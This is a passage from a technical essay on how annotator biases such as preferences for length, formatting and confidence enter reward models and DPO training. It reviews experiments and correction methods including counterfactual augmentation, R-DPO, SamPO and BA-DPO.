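The percentages can also mislead when people and a model lean the same way. Suppose that in every pair, 57% of readers prefer the formatted version. A reward model that captured this perfectly would always score the formatted version higher by $\log(0.57/0.43)$, or about 0.28. It would then rank the formatted version first in 100% of pairs, and a researcher who counted only rankings would report a 43-point gap between the model and the readers. To find an artefact, the researcher has to compare the size of the score difference with the strength of the human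 preference. A difference of 2.0 would exaggerate that preference, because it would predict that 88% of readers prefer the formatted version.

This objection does not apply to padding and jargon. Most people chose against both, so a model that had learned a mild but general dislike of padding would almost never rank the padded version first, but the reward models did so in 60% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a slight regularity in the labels is enough to sway a reward model's choice between two otherwise equal responses. They removed all responses with lists or bold text from a dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added pairs that were identical except for the format, with the formatted response always labelled as preferred. Adding lists to 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs, raised the rate at which the reward model chose lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same amount of bold text raised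 its rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

A policy can use lists nearly everywhere even when its reward model has no artefact, because training the policy amplifies even an accurately learned preference for lists, as in the bread example. The artefact is only the amount by which the reward model favours lists more than the annotators do.

A designer can remove that excess without overruling anyone, because people's choices show where to stop. Removing the lean itself would overrule them. People may prefer lists because lists are easier to scan, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they are mistaken. In Soumik's tests, the judges' preference for markdown also varied with the subject. On a scale from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown), Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1 on mathematics and 0 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability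 for technical answers. If so, a uniform penalty on formatting would remove that gain along with the artefact.

### Repair by synthetic counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, adding artificial training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. For instance, if annotators had preferred a plain answer to the short bread answer, the new pair would rank the same plain answer above a padded version of the short one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

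The recorded labels don't change, but the new ones describe choices that nobody made. These new labels are plausible if the feature makes a response worse or doesn't affect its quality. But if readers like the feature, as many like lists, they might have preferred the altered response to the chosen one.

The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but the results varied greatly between features.

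| Feature | People chose it | Reward models before | Reward models after | Change in disagreement, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 44.9% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 21.7% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | about 31% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | 79.5% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
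| Flattery | about 50% | below people | 7.9 points lower still | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

For jargon, the repair brought the models almost exactly to the human rate, as a correction of an artefact should. For structure, it pushed them about 10 points below people. For flattery, the models were already below people, and the repair widened the gap. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the standard for vagueness was the judgement of the researchers who designed the repair.

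The method overshoots because it doesn't account for how often people prefer the feature. In every synthetic pair, the losing response has the feature, so training lowers the score for lists whether people choose them 20% or 90% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues recognise the overcorrection, and they used only length, jargon and vagueness when they trained a model against several features at once. A designer could go further and stop training when the model's skew matches people's skew on a separate set of pairs.

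General benchmarks do not reveal the problem. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed after the repair, although the models had moved away from human preferences on two features.

### Models that penalise length

Some newer reward models penalise long answers, the opposite of the familiar bias. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where correctness is not a matter of taste. For each problem, the researchers prepared a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one.

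An older model performed at chance with concise solutions but chose the correct one much more often when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and these models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes length from the models' activations, the difference in accuracy between padded and concise solutions shrank in both the older and the newer models.

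This experiment needs no human labels, but it covers only part of the question. A reader may reasonably prefer a 171-word answer to a 477-word one, so a reward model that scores the shorter answer higher is not making an error. The error is scoring a short wrong answer above a longer correct one, and only the comparison with a wrong answer can detect it.

Soumik used two sets of answer pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. The first set paired 50 answers with versions that a language model had expanded without adding new facts. The second paired 25 full answers of about 485 words with copies cut off after about 182 words. A judge that favours length alone chooses the longer answer in both sets, while one that attends to content chooses it only in the second.

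All five judges chose the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time, but they differed in how they treated filler. The share of choices for the longer response minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik instructed the judges to reason step by step, the difference rose to +0.26 for GPT-4o and +0.06 for Claude.

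The test has two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so the longer response was not the one with filler. Soumik also set a tie as the right verdict without asking people to judge the pairs. In votes collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected padding, so the three judges' preference for filler is probably an artefact, but those votes concern other responses.

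These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger judges tend to be less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored judges on their susceptibility to 12 biases. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2, though Claude was still highly susceptible to some of the biases.

Factual questions also allow a stricter test of flattery. *One Bias After Another* selected questions that a reward model could answer and added a user's suggestion to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models tested favoured agreeing with it in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction from the models' activations could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the models' internal signal for agreement overlaps with their signal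 for quality.

When the same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking these above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. People also prefer confident answers, but less strongly. In the votes that Prolific analysed, the response with better calibrated confidence had 9% lower odds of winning. A reward model that prefers confident answers may therefore be imitating people accurately, up to a point. A designer can still correct both the model and the people by showing that a confident answer was wrong, but can't show in the same way that a reader is wrong to like the bread answer with its summary.

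## Why the labels cannot show which preferences are biases

Once a developer has removed the artefacts from an annotator model, any remaining preference for long answers is one that people hold. Could the developer tell whether that preference is a bias, given enough of their labels?

Suppose annotators compare answers that differ only in length and choose the longer one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of one unit of reward, since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The annotators may value the extra length at one unit, have no bias, and pick the shorter answer only through random error. They may instead place no value on length but share a bias of one unit towards it. Length could also be worth 0.4 units to them, with a bias of 0.6. All three explanations predict 73%, so collecting more labels would not favour one over the others.

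The figure is realistic. In MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that the longer response won 73% of the comparisons in which the responses differed markedly in length. Those responses also differed in content, a complication the example leaves out.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only her behaviour and tries to infer both parts from it. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer can already predict what she will do in every situation, so watching her for longer would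 add nothing.

Even this observer cannot work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour proves this. An annotator who picks the long answer about bread may like padding, or she may want brevity and be bad at choosing it.

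The ambiguity becomes dangerous if an AI system acts on the reward it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the system does, it will do badly under at least one possible reward function, falling short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Other ambiguities are milder. For example, doubling every reward does not change which option is best.

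When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They found three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are about as simple as any pair can be, although nobody would accept them as explanations.

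| Planner | Reward | What it means for the bread annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and picks the long answer by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make exactly the choices she makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes all her choices and always picks what she dislikes most |

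Running a planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines of code beyond a program for the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum complexity in any reasonable programming language.

Suppose the annotator actually likes clear answers and slightly overrates length. We could explain the same behaviour by reversing the reward, so that she hates clear answers, and pairing it with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The program for this explanation is hardly longer, so we cannot tell a goal from its exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

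Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the reversed pair, which would be almost as short.

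They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Behaviour is the "is" and the reward is the "ought", and getting from one to the other takes "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The parallel is not exact, because what a person wants could be a fact about her that her behaviour alone does not reveal. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, regards what a person wants as an interpretation that people choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. On either view, a developer who wants to correct an annotator has to decide which of the annotator's tendencies count as errors.

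### What votes settle and what they leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, but a designer working with preference labels can reasonably assume that annotators want better answers, make random errors, and have only one systematic bias, a fixed leaning towards one declared attribute. Ferrara and colleagues proved that even under these assumptions, the labels don't determine the size of that bias.

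Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Each annotator $k$ has a bias parameter $\theta_k$, which acts like extra reward for responses with the attribute:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

The annotator's bias shifts the vote only when exactly one response has the attribute. Otherwise, the bias cancels and the vote depends on the reward alone.

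Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge pairs that differ only in length, and choose the longer answer 55%, 73% and 86% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Each figure is the value of length plus that annotator's bias. Since the value of length is the same for all three, Chloe's bias must be 0.8 higher than Ben's, and Ben's 0.8 higher than Ana's. But the labels are consistent with any value of length. If length is worth 1.0, Ben is unbiased, Ana undervalues length and Chloe overvalues it. If it is worth nothing, all three are biased towards length. If it is worth 1.8, Chloe is unbiased and the other two undervalue length.

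The theorem states this for any number of annotators. If a reward $r$ and biases $\theta_k$ fit the votes best, then for every constant $c$ the following fit exactly as well:

$$r(x,y) + c\,\delta(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_k - c$$

Adding $c$ to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias towards it changes no predicted vote. The votes therefore cannot show the average bias towards length, but they do show how much more biased one annotator is than another. Two people who judge the same pair face the same reward gap, so any difference in their log-odds must come from their biases. Annotators who never judged the same pair can be compared through a chain of annotators in which each shares a pair with the next, provided that the responses in each shared pair differ in the attribute.

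The value of $c$ changes the trained model even though it doesn't affect the predicted votes. Moving $c$ units from the bias to the reward multiplies the policy's odds of giving a response with the attribute, rather than the same response without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The table applies this formula to the original example, assuming that the reference model gives the long and short versions equally often and that training reaches its optimum.

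| Counted as reward | Counted as shared bias | Predicted votes for the longer answer | Policy's odds of the longer answer, $\beta = 1$ | Policy's odds, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

With the weaker penalty, the choice of $c$ determines whether the model writes long answers half the time or practically always.

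Ferrara and colleagues call a rule for choosing $c$ an anchor and describe two. A reference anchor keeps the attribute as common as it is in the reference model, and so treats the annotators' whole shared preference for it as bias. A target anchor sets the attribute's rate in advance. For example, if a model should sign letters with women's and men's names equally often, the required shift at $\beta = 0.1$ is $c = -0.34$ for a model that currently uses women's names 96.7% of the time, but only $0.014$ for one that uses them 46.5% of the time.

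Ferrara and colleagues consider the reference model the only sensible anchor for length, because length has no obvious fair rate. The reference model is still not neutral, since it keeps whatever leanings it acquired in earlier training. In their experiments, they first trained it on the responses that most annotators had chosen, so it may already have picked up some of the annotators' preference for length. They call the choice of anchor "a normative decision" and say that the people it affects should help decide which attributes count as bias.

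### A perfect fit can hide a bias

A fixed leaning towards one attribute is only one way for labels to go wrong. In a broader model, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds limited attention. The log-odds of a vote are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, $a$ is how much of it she notices, and $\eta$ is a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good. It may also mean that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone notices, so that $\Delta$ is large but $a$ is close to zero.

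Xing proved that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the votes exactly. Without further assumptions, researchers cannot separate rewards, attention and default tendencies by collecting more votes, training a larger reward model or starting from a Bayesian prior.

Votes can be inconsistent with any single reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, A must beat C by 1.0. Xing checked for violations in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena. No single reward could represent 4.2% of the pattern, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

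A shared liking for a format does not show up as inconsistency in the votes. It adds the same bonus to every response in that format, and the bonuses cancel when log-odds are summed around a loop of comparisons. A reward model can therefore fit the votes perfectly while counting the bonus as quality.

### Relying on what people recognise as errors

But people recognise one another's errors and often agree about them. Armstrong's essay *Three anchorings* compares three details that might each make someone pay more for chocolates: she has just considered a high number taken from her social security number, the seller is polite instead of rude, or the chocolates taste better. Almost everyone regards the influence of the number as a bias, and Armstrong expects nearly everyone to regard taste as a preference. He expects disagreement about the seller's manners.

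Nobody could sort the cases this way from prices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* adds that such judgements often seem to have predictive power. A designer could use these shared assumptions by asking people which influences on a choice they consider mistakes. This assumes that people agree about the influence in question, and that widespread agreement is a good guide to error.

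People don't always agree about which preferences are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some of them changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other answer. A taste for long answers is more like the response to the rude seller than the response to the number, since some readers find a summary helpful where others see padding.

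### Learning from a known bias

Biased choices can be more informative than rational ones if the designer already knows what the bias is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this with simulated people. In one task, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way however much she values speed, so a designer can learn almost nothing about that preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if she values speed enough, but merges normally if she values it less.

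With four possible reward functions, an observer who knew the driver's planning horizon learned almost nothing about the reward from the far-sighted driver, but gained about half the information needed to identify it with certainty from the most short-sighted one. Chan and colleagues also found that, in small random decision problems, all but one of the kinds of irrationality they simulated could, at some strength, reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did.

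The advantage depends on having the right model of the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random error, the resulting estimates could be worse than those made without using the behaviour at all. Assuming the right type of bias often gave better estimates than assuming rationality, even when the assumed strength was wrong. A designer who knows that annotators overrate length by one unit can conclude from the 73% that length is worth nothing, while a designer who wrongly assumes no bias will conclude that it is worth one unit.

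Chan and colleagues could supply the correct model because they had created the simulated people. They explain that with real people they would have had no independent access to the reward function and would not have found out if their assumptions about people's biases were wrong. Their result shows what a designer gains from knowing a bias, but not how to discover one.

### What experiments add

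Experiments can rule out some explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, used rewritten pairs to separate length from the information that usually comes with it. But even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only the sum of the value of length and the annotators' bias.

Changing the conditions under which annotators judge can reveal more. Suppose they choose the longer answer 73% of the time when they are hurried and 60% when they have ample time. The log-odds of choosing it fall from 1.0 to 0.4, so hurry accounts for 0.6. Calling that part a bias assumes that unhurried judgement is the better standard, which most people would probably accept. The remaining 0.4 could be a preference, a bias or both.

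*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what an AI system could learn by intervening. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while the system sees only her choices. If she mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time will seem to succeed 70% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so the system cannot distinguish the two users by watching, however many choices it sees.

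However, the system can detect some biases if it can make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give the option up, but a user with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it because she discounts evidence against what she already believes. This test requires the system to control the outcomes and identify which are failures. It can also miss a bias that does not depend on beliefs. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. There is no equivalent test for the bread answers, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a closing summary succeeds or fails.

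Another kind of evidence is how people reach their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposite. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each step meant.

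Annotators' written reasons could serve the same purpose if the reasons are accurate. Xing suggests measuring response times, which might help distinguish answers that are equally good from answers whose difference is hard to notice. To use response times, a designer needs a theory of how they relate to attention and value.

### Expert labels and factual answers

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased could determine the missing constant. Suppose professional editors judge the pairs that differ only in length and choose the longer answer 55% of the time. If their bias is zero, length is worth 0.2, and the other annotators, who choose the longer answer 73% of the time, have an average bias of 0.8. But we cannot tell from the editors' labels whether their bias is zero. They may have learned through their work to like brevity more than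 readers do, in which case the correction would replace the readers' taste with the editors'.

In MultiPref, two experts and two crowd workers judged every comparison. A designer can measure how much the two groups differ in their preference for longer responses, but the labels don't show that the experts are unbiased, so using them as the baseline is the designer's choice.

On factual questions, a designer can measure annotators' preference for longer answers by the errors it causes. Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 90% of the time, but only 77% of the time when the wrong answer is longer. If their task is to find the correct answer, the extra length causes 13 more errors per 100 comparisons.

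The corresponding log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.2. This one-unit shift is the same size as the preference for length between otherwise equal answers. But annotators who really value length and are unsure which answer is correct could produce the same shift. A designer who uses the shift to discount votes for the long bread answer has to assume that preferring length is also a mistake when both answers are correct.

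## Discounting a declared bias in the training objective

A designer who makes that assumption can build it into the training objective and leave the labels unchanged. The designer adds a term to the loss that accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so that only the rest counts as evidence of quality.

Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove the bias. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) divide the remedies into changes to the objective and changes to the training examples. Developers can combine the two.

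### Length penalties and length-controlled scores

The first corrections for DPO dealt only with length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO turned a slight difference in the labels into a large one in the model. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 80 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones 76, but models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long. Their method, R-DPO, charges the policy a price $\alpha$ for every token:

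$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

where $u$ is the same quantity as in the DPO loss. The price has a plus sign for the chosen response because annotators do not charge it. The policy learns the reward minus the price, so the loss has to add the price back to predict the annotators' votes.

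The bread answers have 240 and 80 tokens, at four tokens to three words. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra term is 1.6, and the label for the long answer starts with a weight of $\sigma(-1.6)$, or 0.17, instead of 0.5. A label for the short answer would start at 0.83.

With the penalty, Park and colleagues could let the policy move further from the reference model without making its answers longer. At the same average length, the penalised models won up to about 20% more comparisons on the dialogue data and 15% more on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their derivation does not assume that annotators are wrong about length. The reward $r$ is still whatever drives people's choices, and $\alpha$ is a penalty the designer adds for their own reasons.

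Another cause of long answers lies in DPO's arithmetic. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, observed that the log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response can build up a larger total. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both bread answers by 0.01. The totals are 2.4 and 0.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the long answer leads by 0.16 in implicit reward, although no token in it has gained more than any token in the short one. Their method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens:

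$$u_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two responses, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random samples of their tokens. SamPO would draw 80 of the long answer's 240 tokens, and the lead would disappear. Lu and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 12% over DPO. This correction doesn't overrule the annotators, because it changes how DPO adds up tokens and leaves their preference for length alone.

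Researchers also began to discount length when comparing finished models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, has GPT-4 Turbo choose between a model's answers and those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted these choices with a regression, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(m + \phi\,\tanh(d/s) + g_x\big)$$

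where $m$ is the difference in strength between the two models, $d$ the difference in length, $s$ the standard deviation of $d$, and $g_x$ an adjustment for the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Before this correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Discounting length also raised the correlation between the AI judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The estimate can fail for a model that never gives short answers, or never gives long ones, because the regression needs both to compare. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not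 check for this.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same kind of regression to the human votes themselves, with terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Closer agreement with people can't justify this adjustment, since it removes something people voted for. The researchers warn that length may accompany real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps.

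### A separate term for the annotators' bias

BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, uses the same device during training: it fits a term for the bias and then leaves that term out of the finished policy. Unlike R-DPO, it works for any declared attribute that a program can read from the response, and it estimates the size of the discount from the votes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u + b_k)\big], \qquad b_k = \theta_k\big(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big)$$

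As before, $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias towards that attribute. The term $b_k$ is positive when the annotator chose the response with the attribute, negative when she chose the one without it, and zero when both responses have it or neither does.

The weight of each update is $\sigma(-u-b_k)$. For an annotator with $\theta_k = 1$, the weights are as follows.

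| Vote | Bias term | Weight at the start ($u = 0$) | Weight when $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the short answer over the long one | −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Between two answers of similar length | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| For the long answer over the short one | +1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A vote that agrees with the bias changes the policy less because the loss already accounts for the bias. At the start of training, a bias of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that the annotator will choose the long answer. The policy update is therefore scaled by 0.27 if she chooses the long answer and by 0.73 if she chooses the short one despite her bias.

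Suppose annotators with this bias cast 100 votes on two answers that differ only in length, and 73 go to the long one. Under BA-DPO, those 73 votes push the policy towards the long answer with a total weight of 73 × 0.27, or about 20, and the other 27 push it back with 27 × 0.73, also about 20, so the policy does not move. Under DPO the totals would be 36.5 and 13.5, and the policy would learn to write the longer answer. If the long answer were also better and won 85 votes, the BA-DPO totals would be about 23 and 11, so the policy would still learn to prefer it.

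Training adjusts the biases and the policy together. $\theta$ starts at zero and rises while responses with the attribute win more often than the loss predicts. Developers who do not know who cast each vote can use a single $\theta$ for everyone. If they do know, they can add a deviation for each annotator to the shared average.

The individual deviations do not change the policy much, because a policy's output cannot depend on who cast a vote, but they do contain information about the annotators. In a test with simulated annotators, the estimates correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the biases the researchers had set. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

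### Keeping a rate or setting one

The votes do not determine the size of a shared bias, so the designer has to choose between the reference anchor and a target anchor. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate of the attribute. No term in the loss requires this; it happens because $\theta$ learns faster than the policy and absorbs the shared preference first.

The result therefore depends on training settings. In one check on the smallest model, Ferrara and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and then quadrupled the policy's learning rate. The share of a planted bias's effect that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for one bias and from 84% to 55% for another, although the estimate of one of these biases had hardly changed. BA-DPO also removes less bias when each annotator has a separate $\theta$ without a shared average, because each $\theta$ learns only from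 that annotator's votes and changes too slowly. On real data, this version removed just 17% of the length that DPO had added.

For an attribute with a defensible fair rate, such as the names in signatures, the designer can set a target instead. The reward shift that takes the policy from its current rate $p$ to the desired rate $t$ is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

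### Names with a planted bias

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators whose bias they knew. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from a public dataset and added signatures with first names that signal a gender and a race. On average, the 60 simulated annotators favoured women's names by about one unit of log-odds and names common among Black Americans by about the same amount, though a third of them leaned slightly against the latter. The table shows the probability that the policy gives to each kind of name when it signs an answer, for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

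| | Women's names, 0.5B | Black-coded names, 0.5B | Women's names, 8B | Black-coded names, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| Share of DPO's shift removed | 89% | 81% | 95% | 93% |

The answers, with their signatures removed, did not score lower on a reward model, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than under DPO. A method that gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the policy fits worst removed only 4 to 18% of the shift, because it corrects for disagreement and the annotators mostly shared this bias. BA-DPO did less well on the black-coded names in the small model because some annotators had the opposite bias. Their votes partly cancelled the others', so the shared $\theta$ was lower than the average bias.

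Two features of the test favour BA-DPO. The simulated annotators voted according to the formula that the method assumes, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge. The rates also come from the model's probabilities over all 89 names, not from the signatures it wrote. In the small model's written answers, the share of women's names was 61% for the reference model, 100% for DPO and 74% for BA-DPO. For black-coded names, the shares were 79%, 100% and 91%. BA-DPO therefore removed about two thirds of DPO's shift towards women's names and two fifths of its shift towards black-coded names.

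Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because the usual sampling method distorts the rates. It drops unlikely continuations, and many of the black-coded names share a likely first syllable, such as "La" or "Ta", which makes them less likely to be dropped. Their measure isolates the effect of training on the policy, but users see the written signatures.

They also used a target rate to repair the small model after DPO had biased it. They took the policy's signed answers, made copies that differed only in the gender or race that the name suggested, and trained on each pair in both orders with a fixed bias term. They used no annotators. Without the bias term, these pairs would be ties, like those Moya and colleagues add to preference data to teach a policy indifference.

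The shift given by the formula brought the rates only to 74% and 75%, because training ended too early. A larger shift brought them to 50% and 47% on average. In one of these runs, 69% of the written signatures still had a Black woman's name. The same procedure also moved the rates close to 30% and 70% when those were the targets, so it can add a bias as easily as it can remove one.

### Length and real annotators

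The second test used the real annotators' choices in MultiPref, where nobody knows how much of the preference for length is bias. These are the results for the small model.

| | Average tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Held-out gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | – | +12.6 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 341 | 45% | +1.9 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | 77% | −4.0 |
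| SamPO | 421 | −38% | +8.8 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO removed 50% of the added length and R-DPO 89%, while SamPO's answers were again slightly longer than DPO's. R-DPO would be the better method if the aim were to return to the reference model's length. But a longer answer is sometimes the better one, so the token count cannot show where a correction should stop. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also measured the held-out gap:

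$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on pairs that differ in the attribute} - \text{accuracy on pairs that do not}$$

Accuracy is how often the policy's implicit reward ranks two responses as an annotator did, measured on held-out labels. A policy that has learned the annotators' preference for length will predict their choices better when the lengths differ. In a separate set of runs, DPO's policy correctly predicted 64.0% of choices between responses of clearly different lengths and 52.1% of the others. The figures were 52.6% and 51.6% for BA-DPO, and 46.9% and 51.7% for R-DPO.

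An accuracy below 50% means that R-DPO's policy disagreed with the annotators more often than it agreed when lengths differed. Annotators chose the longer response in 73% of these pairs, so a policy that always ranked it first would match them 73% of the time, and one that never did would match them 27% of the time. If length were the only link between a policy's rankings and the annotators' choices, DPO's 64.0% accuracy would mean that its policy ranked the longer response first in about 80% of pairs, compared with 56% for BA-DPO and 43% for R-DPO. Under that assumption, R-DPO replaced a preference for long responses with a mild preference for short ones.

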